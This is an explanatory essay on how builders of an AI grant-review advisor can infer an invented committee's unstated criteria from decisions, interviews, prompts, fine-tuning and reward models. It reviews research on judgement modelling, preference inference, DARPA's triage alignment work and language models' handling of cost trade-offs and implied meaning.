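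According to Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, ten years of research had shown that such equations could predict many experts' judgements about as well as the experts' own consistency allowed. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) likewise cite hundreds of studies in which the equations were useful models of judgement, even if they did not match people's mental steps.

A model can't infer a weight for a feature that never varies across past decisions. Every member of the invented committee would reject a proposal for a project that was already finished, but the committee has never received one, so this rule can't be inferred from its decisions. A simple sum also misses criteria that depend on each other, such as when a member objects to a lone leader only if the grant lasts for years. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated the growth potential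 of stocks from 11 factors, and both combined the factors in ways a simple sum could not capture. Builders can add terms for combinations of features, but each extra term requires more cases.

### The invented committee's 40 proposals

The builders label the invented committee's 40 files for novelty and for dependence on one person, then count how many of the recorded discussions mention each factor.

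| Feature | Discussions that mention it | Funded with the feature | Funded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 30 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Depends on one person | 2 | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of funding in two groups. The odds for novel proposals were 11 to 9, and for the others 10 to 10, so the odds ratio is

(11 × 10) / (9 × 10) ≈ 1.2

Novelty hardly seems to matter. For staffing, the odds were 15 to 5 for projects that did not depend on one person and 6 to 14 for those that did:

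(15 × 14) / (5 × 6) = 7

The committee's odds of funding a project were seven times as high if someone else could continue it. Ranking the two criteria by how often they were mentioned would have reversed their order.

With only 40 cases, however, both odds ratios are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 28 for staffing and from about 0.35 to 4.2 for novelty, so novelty could quadruple the odds or cut them by more than half. The files are good evidence that staffing, or something associated with it, matters. They are weaker evidence that it matters more than novelty, since the ratio of the two odds ratios, about 5.7, has a rough interval from 0.9 to 37.

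The features may also overlap. New techniques often start with one person, so suppose that 13 of the 20 novel projects depend on one person, as do 7 of the other 20. The following breakdown fits all the totals above.

| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one person | 5 of 13 funded | 1 of 7 funded |
| Does not | 6 of 7 funded | 9 of 13 funded |

In this version, the committee funds novel projects more often in both rows. A standard method of combining the rows gives an odds ratio for novelty of about 3.2. The first calculation gave only 1.2 because novel projects were also more likely to have the staffing problem. Builders who relied on that figure would have told the advisor to ignore a criterion that members talked about constantly and may well have used.

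Regression can separate the effects of two overlapping features only if enough cases have one without the other. If 18 of the 20 one-person projects asked for small grants and 18 of the 20 team projects asked for large ones, only four proposals could show which feature the committee objects to, and a single unusual decision among them could change the answer.

No calculation can correct for a feature that is missing from the files. Members may have met some of the lone applicants at conferences and found them disorganised. If nobody wrote this down, the regression will attribute its effect to whichever recorded feature correlates with it, most likely staffing. But if builders respond by coding everything they can think of, some irrelevant features may look important by chance. If they test 30 irrelevant features one at a time at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they should expect one or two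 to do so.

Each member's individual marks would help more than additional features. Five members marking 40 proposals would provide 200 judgements, though these would not all be independent because the members mark the same proposals. Fitting a separate equation for each member could also show, for example, that two members care a great deal about staffing while the others are indifferent to it.

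### Whether people know their own weights

If people could state their weights accurately, builders would not need statistics to infer them from past decisions. Early research suggested that people could not. But John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, reported that newer studies had not confirmed this, and that influential papers still repeated the old view, such as Nisbett and Wilson's paper on people who misreport their reasons. Some of the early work was also tentative. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of a method because of limitations in their sample and cases.

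It is hard to mark people's stated weights when nobody knows the true ones, so John and Edwards taught people a formula. In their first experiment, nine students each guessed the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds and saw the correct price after each guess. The price was

200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carats + 500 + random error

with each attribute scored from 0 to 10. The students then ranked the four attributes and said how many times more important each was than the least important one. Over this experiment and a second one, with 17 people in total, valuations based on the stated weights were close to those based on the true weights. But three of the nine students in the first experiment stated weights that did not match their own last 50 guesses. Applying four weights at once is harder than stating them, so a mismatch does not have to mean that someone lacks insight.

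The best recent evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices and correlated them with the weights that person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

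Part of this accuracy came from participants who had used only one attribute, about half of those in the studies of homes. Without them, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, described the weights less accurately than the participant did. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that an observer can't work out from the choices alone. An advisor that learns only from past decisions has the same kind of information as those observers.

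Accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective did no better than others. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and they had all nine attributes in front of them, whereas a committee reading a forty-page proposal has no such list. Morris and colleagues show that many people can weigh criteria they have been given, which fits Bond and colleagues' finding that people recognise objectives they had failed to list. Builders of an AI advisor may therefore have a bigger problem with missing criteria than with misjudged weights.

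Some mismatches come from the comparison itself. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a policy, one from a person's judgements and one from the person's description, and either attempt can fail. For instance, a member who rejects every one-person project outright can't express this by dividing 100 points among her criteria, so she will seem to lack insight. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of their participants weighed up all the attributes the way earlier researchers had assumed everyone did. An older study, *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, found close agreement between stated and statistical policies when the stated policies were essentially simple sums.

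People may also recognise weights that they can't state. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), people could often pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors were no better at identifying the prescribing policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived statistically from their decisions.

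The builders could show each member of the invented committee five charts without names, each showing one member's fitted weights, and ask which is hers. One correct answer means little, because she has a one in five chance of guessing it and some charts may look alike. The discussion afterwards may be more useful. According to Doherty and colleagues, showing people the weights behind their judgements has helped them to negotiate and resolve disagreements. A member who sees a large weight on staffing can say whether she recognises it, and whether it should have been labelled "cost".

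### Models that predict better than the people they describe

Fitted weights leave out whatever a person does inconsistently, which can be an advantage. Goldberg used judgements by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using a personality questionnaire. He fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings using the questionnaire's 11 scores. The equations contained no information about which patients were actually psychotic.

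The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the equations' predictions averaged 0.31. The gain was small but consistent: 86 per cent of the equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they described. Goldberg explained it as a balance between what an equation loses and what it gains:

gain = *G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

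*R*ₛ is how well the equation reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and *R*ₑ is how well the best possible equation predicts the diagnoses. *G* is the agreement between the two equations. *C* measures whether the psychologist is right when she departs from her own equation. With Goldberg's average figures, the first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, which is the gain from removing inconsistency. The second part is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046, which is the loss from removing real insight that the equation can't represent. The difference is 0.026, close to the average gain of 0.028 that Goldberg reports.

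The equations' advantage over the psychologists shrank when he fitted them to fewer cases. At one of the seven sites, he fitted equations to 33 of 200 patients and tested them on the rest. They beat the psychologists in 62 per cent of comparisons, down from 100 per cent when he fitted and tested them on all 200. The invented committee has 40 files, only slightly more than 33.

Averaging several people's judgements also removes inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A committee that averages its members' marks already removes some of this inconsistency, so an equation may improve on one member's judgement without improving on the committee's.

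In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Robyn Dawes similarly found that an equation fitted to a university admissions committee's judgements predicted students' success better than the committee did. Two of the standard measures available to the committee, each used alone, also predicted success better than it did. Other factors presumably matter too, but Dawes wrote that the committee knew only vaguely, if at all, what they were, and could not assess them. He concluded that trying to assess them had made its predictions worse.

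This challenges the assumption that unstated criteria are a form of expertise. But *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that the same study measured success by faculty ratings of graduate students, and faculty can rate only students who were admitted. The ratings therefore cannot show how well the committee judged the applicants it rejected. A grant committee may also want things that no measure of success covers, such as a fair spread of money between fields.

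*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) claims that even equations with random weights could predict better than real judges. If so, an equation can predict outcomes well while misrepresenting how much each criterion matters to the person it describes. Averaging out a person's inconsistency also leaves in any mistake they make every time. Detecting such a bias doesn't settle whether an advisor should keep it.

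### Separating preferences from mistakes

Policy capturing treats every decision separately, but some decisions make sense only as part of a sequence. Inverse reinforcement learning is designed for these. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, meaning a numerical score for what happens, and trains a program to collect as much of it as possible. The inverse version starts with someone's actions and searches for a reward that would explain them. It commonly assumes that people choose better actions more often, though not always:

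probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value includes rewards that the action makes possible later, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose the committee funds a small pilot study and, a year later, the full project. An analyst using policy capturing might conclude that the committee likes small grants. Inverse reinforcement learning can represent the pilot as a way to find out whether the full project is worth funding.

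Past choices can't determine β and the person's values separately, because the formula's predictions depend only on their product. The formula predicts the same choices for someone with a β of 2, who usually picks what she values most, as for someone with a β of −2 and values of the opposite sign, who usually picks what she values least. The method works only because its users assume that β is positive.

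Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a general argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They explain a person's behaviour with two parts: a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes any errors of reasoning. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward could produce that behaviour if paired with the right planner. Even knowing what a person would do in every situation is therefore not enough to infer what she wants.

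Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, also fails. One very simple explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what she does and reasons perfectly. Another is that she wants nothing and just behaves that way, and a third is that she wants the reverse and always gets it wrong. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. All three explanations come close to the minimum because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable explanation would include separate information about her wants and her errors, so it is likely to be more complex.

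At least two explanations fit the invented committee's 40 decisions. Members may fear paying for unfinished work and judge the risk correctly, or they may care no more about this than other committees do but greatly overestimate how often lone researchers fall ill. An advisor could correct the overestimate by showing members the actual rate, but this should change nothing if they already judge the risk correctly.

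The argument depends on inferring preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, without assuming any limits on how people might reason. Most replies reject that restriction. People almost never want the opposite of everything they choose, and researchers can study typical errors in tasks where they know what someone wants, such as winning money. Assuming that people make similar errors elsewhere rules out many strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but argue that the assumptions can't come from observing the behaviour.

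Asking people what they want still requires an assumption, because a statement is also behaviour and has to be treated as a sincere report. Most people would grant that assumption, but it would be wrong for a member who is withholding her real reason. Someone could also object to the measure of complexity, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Another possible objection is to the claim that believable explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with an informal argument.

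The problem is less serious for an advisor that only predicts the committee's decisions, because the competing explanations all imply the same behaviour. It becomes serious when the advisor suggests that members have made a mistake.

### Choices that depend on the alternatives

Some errors are regular enough to model. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, each option has a fixed value, and adding a new option can't increase the chance of choosing an old one. Real choices sometimes break this rule. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, the same London trip without coffee, raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40 per cent.

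A model that assumes fixed values and simple random error would infer the wrong preferences from such choices. De Peuter and colleagues use a theory from cognitive science in which people's preferences stay the same but people are unsure of their own valuations, so they also compare the options' features, sometimes wrongly. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and that is evidence that London with coffee is a good option. The researchers trained neural networks to approximate the theory's calculations, which would otherwise take too long. They also added a second mechanism that lets the other available options change the weight of each feature.

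They tested their models on four data sets, in which people chose between hotels, voting districts, cars or rental properties. On three of them, the combined model reduced prediction error by between 4 and 7 per cent compared with Bradley–Terry, and no other model did better. On cars, a simpler model of context effects predicted best. These gains are modest given the size of the data sets. The researchers could fit a separate model to each person only for the rental properties, where each person had made many choices.

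Forty decisions are too few to fit such a model for the invented committee, but the advisor's builders can still record which proposals the committee considered at the same meeting. A one-person project might have won because it was considered alongside a nearly identical project with a weaker plan. An advisor given only the winner's file would infer that the committee cared little about staffing.

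### Checking words against decisions

Shapiro and Wilson used interest rate decisions to check an inflation target that they had estimated from tone. The same approach works with a list of criteria. The builders can draw candidate criteria from what members say, so that they don't have to test every feature in the files, and then use past decisions to check which candidates are related to the outcome. Where the statements and the decisions disagree, the builders can ask members about the specific difference.

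| Criterion (invented committee) | In members' words | In the 40 decisions | What the builders ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Mentioned constantly | Weak relationship | Members mark two projects with the same staff, one more original |
| Dependence on one person | Almost never mentioned | Strong relationship | Members mark a one-person project with a small budget and a large one |
| Public engagement | Ticked on a list | No relationship | Members mark a proposal with and without it |
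| Project still unfinished | Included when members list everything | No variation | Nothing, if all five members agree |

The builders can also combine interviews and past decisions in one estimate. Suppose members say in interviews, before seeing the fitted weights, that having a second person roughly doubles a project's odds. The builders decide to trust this about as much as the 40 files, which gave an odds ratio of 7. Averaging on the logarithmic scale gives a combined ratio of about 3.7, with an interval from roughly 1.4 to 10. This interval is narrower than the one from the files alone, but the result depends on how much the builders trust what members say. Averaging also works poorly when the two sources really disagree. If members are playing down the criterion in interviews, the average will match neither what they say nor how they decide.

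Language models make it easy to turn a person's written priorities into numerical weights. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, describe an earlier system, LISTEN, which uses such priorities in two ways. In one, a language model turns the description into a weighted formula and revises it in stages. In the other, the model picks the best option from each of several batches and then chooses among those winners. Both versions start from what the person wrote, so a criterion she left out may be missing from both the formula and the choices.

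Builders with only 40 files could also have a language model play each committee member and decide on hundreds of invented proposals, but its decisions may be unreliable. Boresta and colleagues tested the reliability of such substitutes, using Qwen3.5 models in the roles of patients, physicians and operations staff. In one task, the models repeatedly chose between two plans for an emergency department, which differed in average waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Predictions of new choices based on this order improved when they also used the differences between the plans for only two of the six combinations of model and role.

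In a separate task, the models rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime at an outpatient clinic. Models in different roles gave different ratings. Discussion between them could erase or reverse these differences, but averaging their ratings preserved them. The researchers did not compare any of these preferences with those of real patients or staff, so even consistent answers would not have shown that the models had the right weights. Their check for order effects is also worth using with human members. If the builders show matched proposals in random order and include the order in the regression, they can see whether a member who seems to prefer well-staffed projects is just choosing whichever proposal she reads first.

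## Putting the preferences into a prompt or into training

Suppose that interviews, recordings, past decisions and matched proposals all indicate that the invented committee marks a project down if nobody but the applicant could finish it, but drops the objection if there is a trained deputy. The builders can put this criterion into the advisor in five ways, and their choice affects how easily a committee member can correct it.

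| Route | What the advisor gets (invented committee) | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Written list in the prompt | "Take off about three marks if nobody but the applicant could finish the project. A trained deputy removes the objection." | Edit the sentence |
| Past cases in the prompt | Summaries of two similar instruments: one that only the applicant could build, refused, and one with a deputy, funded | Replace a case or fix its summary |
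| Retrieved passages | A member asking "Does anyone else there know how to use it?", with her marks before and after the answer | Delete the passage or add a note to it |
| Fine-tuning | New parameter values, with no sentence about staffing anywhere | Change the examples and train again |
| Reward model | A score about 2.2 points higher for a project with a deputy than for the same project without one | Collect new comparisons and train again |

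### How each route works

#### A written list of criteria

The builders describe each criterion in a sentence or two, with its approximate weight and any exceptions, and ask the members to edit the wording. They then include the list in the prompt with every new proposal. A few interviews can supply enough material for the list, and members can read all of it.

The list leaves out whatever nobody put into words. The member who says that a work plan "reads thin" could contribute only that phrase, and a model might take it to mean that the plan is too short. Words also express weights poorly. "Mark down heavily" could mean one mark or four, and even "three marks" is only an average over past projects.

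#### Past cases with their decisions

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The builders summarise past proposals in a common format, add the decision on each, and put these examples before the new proposal. Summaries of all 40 files from the invented committee would fit in the prompt, but pairs of proposals that differ almost only in staffing would show the criterion most clearly.

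Examples can convey a preference that nobody can describe, if the summaries include the feature behind it. If they give only the topic, method and budget, the model can't learn anything about staffing. It may also learn a coincidental pattern, such as the smaller budgets of one-person projects. Members can check the summaries for accuracy, but they can't see what the model has learned from them.

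#### Passages retrieved from the record

Years of transcripts may be too long for a prompt, and most of their content is irrelevant to any particular proposal. In retrieval-augmented generation, the builders cut the record into passages, and software converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a proposal arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the proposal's and adds them to the prompt. The builders need only a searchable record, and they can show members which passages the advisor received.

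However, a search by meaning mostly finds passages on the same topic. A telescope proposal will bring up old remarks about telescopes, but the best precedent may be the river survey whose insects only one person could identify. Members also mentioned dependence on one person in just 2 of the 40 discussions, so the search will usually return remarks about novelty instead. The builders can label each past case with the criteria that seem to have affected it, then search by label as well as topic.

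#### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model, the builders train it on most of the past cases and use the rest to check its predictions. A model fine-tuned on transcripts will learn to talk like the members, so it will talk about novelty. One fine-tuned on decisions has to learn what separates the funded proposals from the others. Leong's plan to imitate wise people relies largely on their writing and conversation, so the resulting model could also learn how they talk rather than how they decide.

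Forty decisions are very few to train a model on, and members can find out what it has learned only by giving it test proposals. If its answers are wrong, the builders have to change the examples and retrain it, which may alter other answers.

#### A reward model

A reward model gives each option a score, *r*. The builders show members pairs of proposals, ask which they would rather fund, and train the model to score the chosen proposal higher. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

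probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If members choose the version with a deputy nine times out of ten, its score should be about 2.2 points higher than the other version's, because 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) is about 0.9. The builders can use these scores to rank proposals or to train a language model to recommend high-scoring ones.

Members may find it easier to compare two proposals than to state weights, but training usually takes many comparisons. The builders could pair each of the 21 funded proposals with each of the 19 refused ones to get 399 comparisons, but these would contain no more information than the original 40 decisions. The trained model also gives scores without reasons, so a member who wants to know whether staffing matters has to alter a proposal's staffing and see whether its score changes.

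With only 40 files, the builders should probably start with a written list and a few well-matched cases. They may lose some tacit preferences this way, but the members can correct what the advisor has been given.

### Compressing comparisons into written principles

Comparisons can also produce a text for members to read. In constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback based on a written set of principles, called a constitution, and developers use the feedback to train a model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with people's choices between pairs of texts and looks for a short list of principles that leads a language model to make the same choices.

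The method has five steps. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups principles with similar meanings, then keeps one from each group at random. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which text the principle favours, if it is relevant. Finally, the software discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong.

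A model that already shares people's tastes can predict their choices without any principles, so the researchers also reversed the choices in a set of human judgements about chatbot answers. They derived principles from 65 pairs of answers and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed choices when it had the principles, compared with 27 per cent when it picked the better answer without them. With 324 pairs for deriving the principles and 324 for testing, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent. The principles did not clearly improve agreement with the original choices.

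Given the same principles, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices, so a correct list is not enough if the model can't follow it. Agreement also fell to chance or below in the experiments with reversed preferences when the researchers skipped testing and filtering the principles. Builders who ask a language model to explain a committee's decisions and paste its answer into a prompt skip the same steps.

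The principles can reveal preferences that few people would state. For example, the principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57 per cent of the choices in each of two large data sets. But Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match people's choices without being their reason, and that different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well. For the invented committee, the 10 per cent rule could remove a criterion that rarely applies, such as access to data, even if that criterion is decisive when it does apply.

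A small amount of data may be enough to describe one person's tastes. The researchers produced three principles for each of two chatbot users, from 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each set improved predictions for its own user but worked poorly for the other. But the researchers tested the principles on the same choices they had used to derive them, so the results don't show that the principles could predict new choices. On these small data sets, a fine-tuned reward model did worse than the written principles, though the researchers expect that one trained on extensive data might do better.

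A ranked list still doesn't show how much each principle counts. Other researchers have come closer to a rubric, which scores an option on each of several criteria. According to Findeis and colleagues, Go and colleagues (2024) scored texts on 13 fixed features and used regression to find the weights, while Liu and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose criteria for judging text and tested them against people's scores. The first approach is close to policy capturing with a language model coding the cases. It lets members dispute both the criteria and their weights, but someone has to choose the 13 features.

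### Matching medics' decisions

Those experiments concerned people's tastes in text, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to match the judgement of professionals in a programme called In the Moment. DARPA (2022) announced it for decisions with no agreed right answer, starting with battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. Because experts disagree, researchers can't score an AI system against a correct answer, so they test whether it decides as a trusted person would and whether people are willing to delegate decisions to it. Turek (2024), then the programme's manager, describes trust as this willingness to delegate.

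#### Measuring a medic's attributes

The researchers describe each decision-maker by a few attributes, or tendencies that affect difficult choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses six: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, staying with current patients, rewarding good behaviour, and doing the most good overall. The researchers drew on earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

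Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured attributes through invented triage cases. For example, a medic might have to choose between several moderately injured patients and one in critical condition. Her choice indicates how much she prioritizes saving the most lives. Early analysis suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. The researchers used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve showing how often she made each kind of choice. The curve preserves variation that an average would hide, but it omits any criterion the researchers didn't ask about.

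#### Prompting the model

Hu and colleagues put the definition of an attribute in the prompt and described how a person with a high or low level of it would behave. They tested language models on 62 scenarios. To make the answers more reliable, they asked each model five times with the prompt for the desired level and five times with the prompt for the opposite level. Choosing an option counted as a vote for it under the first prompt and a vote against it under the second.

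The best model, Llama 2 13B, chose the answer matching a high level of an attribute in 49 per cent of cases without the description, 80 per cent with it, and 83 per cent with both the description and the voting. For low levels, the figures were 51, 76 and 86 per cent. Falcon 7B barely improved overall. But the people who wrote the scenarios also labelled the answers, and they made the link to each attribute obvious. The test therefore shows that some models could follow a clear description, but gives little evidence of whether they would match a real medic.

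*ALIGN* (2025), which describes related software, gives an example of such a change. A medic must choose between treating an injured thief and treating the less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. The model first chose the thief because his injuries were worse. When prompted to favour people who had behaved well, it chose the other patient and cited "moral merit". *DecisionFlow* (2025) similarly includes a sample prompt for explaining the model's choice according to a given ethical stance. An explanation written to fit a requested stance is poor evidence of what determined the model's choice.

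Cohn and colleagues also used a system that retrieves and adapts past triage decisions. It searches by the decision-maker's profile as well as the patient's condition, so it could find a useful precedent that a search by topic would miss.

#### Scoring agreement

Hu and colleagues scored agreement as the share of answers that matched the label for the requested level. Cohn and colleagues compared the pattern of a person's answers, *P*, with the AI system's pattern, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

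JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(½*P* + ½*Q*) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

H is entropy, as in the calculation for choosing interview questions. The divergence is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap at all. But a medic and an AI system can have identical patterns and still disagree about every case, for example if the medic favours saving the most lives in five of ten cases and the AI system favours it in the other five.

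In the first structured experiment, with 32 participants including medics, doctors and nurses, agreement with the AI system did not significantly predict trust in it. The researchers thought about 12 questions per attribute were too few. After they revised the scenarios, agreement predicted trust for saving the most lives but not for patients' later quality of life. Agreement predicted trust for both once they rescored the answers using a larger group's responses. Since they developed the new scoring after seeing the results, it needs confirmation with new participants.

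McVay, de Visser and colleagues report stronger results from 64 military medical staff, using four different attributes, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. When participants had to choose between delegating to an AI system matched to their attributes and delegating to an unmatched one, they preferred the matched one 85 per cent of the time. The correlation between agreement and trust was weak, at about 0.22. This is better evidence about professionals than the chatbot studies, but the participants judged invented cases, and willingness to delegate doesn't show that an AI system has captured someone's reasons.

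The programme has since moved into cybersecurity. Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent. A grant committee that wants advice does not need a delegation target.

### Whether descriptions or examples work better

The DARPA-funded paper *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples help a model that already has a description of the preferences it should match. The researchers used one set of chatbot answers to moral questions and another that people had labelled for qualities such as helpfulness and length. They described a target, such as high fairness and low loyalty, and asked small language models to pick the answer closest to it.

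Adding five similar cases to the prompt, each with the correct choice, did not help. Across two models and two data sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. Examples helped slightly when the model instead scored every answer on each attribute and a formula chose the answer whose scores were closest to the target. With this method, five examples with their scores raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

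All of these accuracies were between 48 and 57 per cent, not far above chance. Larger models might learn more from examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the scoring method reached 68 per cent accuracy on the second data set, compared with 57 per cent when the same model chose directly from a description. Examples also had little to add in this experiment, because the description already specified the whole target. The experiment therefore didn't test whether examples can convey a criterion that the description leaves out, which is the main reason to use them for a tacit preference.

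Separating the scores from the choice could still help with professional decisions. The language model could score each of the invented committee's proposals for novelty and staffing, and a formula could then apply weights estimated from past decisions. A member who disagreed with the advice could see whether the model's staffing score was wrong or the formula gave staffing too much weight. The researchers' formula would be unsuitable here, though, because it gives every attribute equal weight and penalises scores above the target as much as scores below it. A project with more deputies than the target would therefore lose marks.

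### Whether a prompted objective governs the choices

A model can repeat an instruction correctly without following it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this by inferring models' priorities from their decisions. They gave four models, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever or a crying infant. They asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition, and in a separate query asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the relative weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the model's choices.

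The models described their own priorities poorly. When the researchers asked a model what costs it would use, the costs it gave matched its actual decisions in only 24 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Costs estimated from its decisions matched in 61 to 82 per cent, though they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions. With three options, random guesses would match about a third of the time, so some of the models' own descriptions were nearly useless. A committee therefore can't check how an advisor weighs the costs by asking it.

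Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, 12.5 per cent of the estimated cost ratios moved the wrong way with high reasoning, and 25 per cent did with minimal reasoning. Adding other information could also change a model's priorities. When the prompt included the true probability of illness, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. By analogy, builders who add the failure rate of one-person projects to a prompt might also change how the advisor weighs other considerations.

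Newer models did better on a simpler task. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 variants of emergency cases. The models had to decide whether to send each patient to an emergency department. The prompt gave the cost of a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral, from one hundredth to 100 times as high. If this ratio is *R*, a model that follows it should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency is above

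1 / (1 + *R*)

For a ratio of 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratios closely across most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

These are professional decisions, but the cases were written vignettes and the researchers chose the ratios. The results show how well models follow a trade-off that someone has already stated, but not how to find the right one for a particular doctor or committee.

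If a model doesn't follow the ratio accurately, builders can apply the threshold outside the model. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose a ratio, collect a modest number of cases that its clinicians have reviewed, and find the threshold on the model's probabilities that minimises errors weighted by that ratio. This can work even if the model consistently overestimates risk, as long as it ranks patients correctly.

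If the invented committee thinks funding a project that collapses is three times as bad as refusing one that would have succeeded, it should refuse projects with more than a 1/4 chance of collapse. The builders could have the model estimate that probability and apply the cut-off themselves. But to adjust the cut-off for the model's errors, they would need to know how comparable projects turned out, and the committee has outcomes only for the 21 projects it funded.

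## When an AI gives stated words too much weight

An advisor can have the right material in its prompt and still give bad advice because it takes the members' words at face value. People in meetings hint, exaggerate and leave out what their colleagues already know, and rely on their listeners to work out what they mean.

### What is said and what is meant

Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) gives the standard philosophical account of how listeners understand more than a speaker says. Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what she implies by saying it in a particular context, and called the implied part an implicature. Listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which means being truthful, relevant and clear, and giving as much information as they need. If a remark seems to fall short, they look for a meaning that would make it a sensible contribution.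 One of Grice's examples is a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance. The referee must know more than that, so readers conclude that he has a low opinion of the candidate's philosophy.

Suppose a member of the invented committee asks whether an applicant can finish her instrument in three years, and a colleague replies, "She's the only one who knows how it works." The reply doesn't literally answer the question, but the first member assumes it is meant to and infers that the colleague has doubts. If the colleague then adds, "but she's been training someone since March", the doubts largely disappear, although the first statement is still true. Grice considered it typical of implicature that a speaker can cancel what she implied without contradicting what she said.

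The first member could understand the hint only because she already knew that the committee worries about projects that depend on one person. An advisor that lacks this criterion may miss hints about it. Many unstated preferences also come without a hint. The colleague expected people to understand what she meant, but a member with a tacit preference isn't trying to convey it.

### How well language models take a hint

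Tests of how well AI models understand implied meaning go out of date quickly. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and colleagues found that models differed most from people in interpreting humour, irony, and remarks that break a conversational rule to make a point. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models' interpretations with people's. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came closest. Smaller models did worse, which could make their replies "overly literal". Developers have since released much stronger models.

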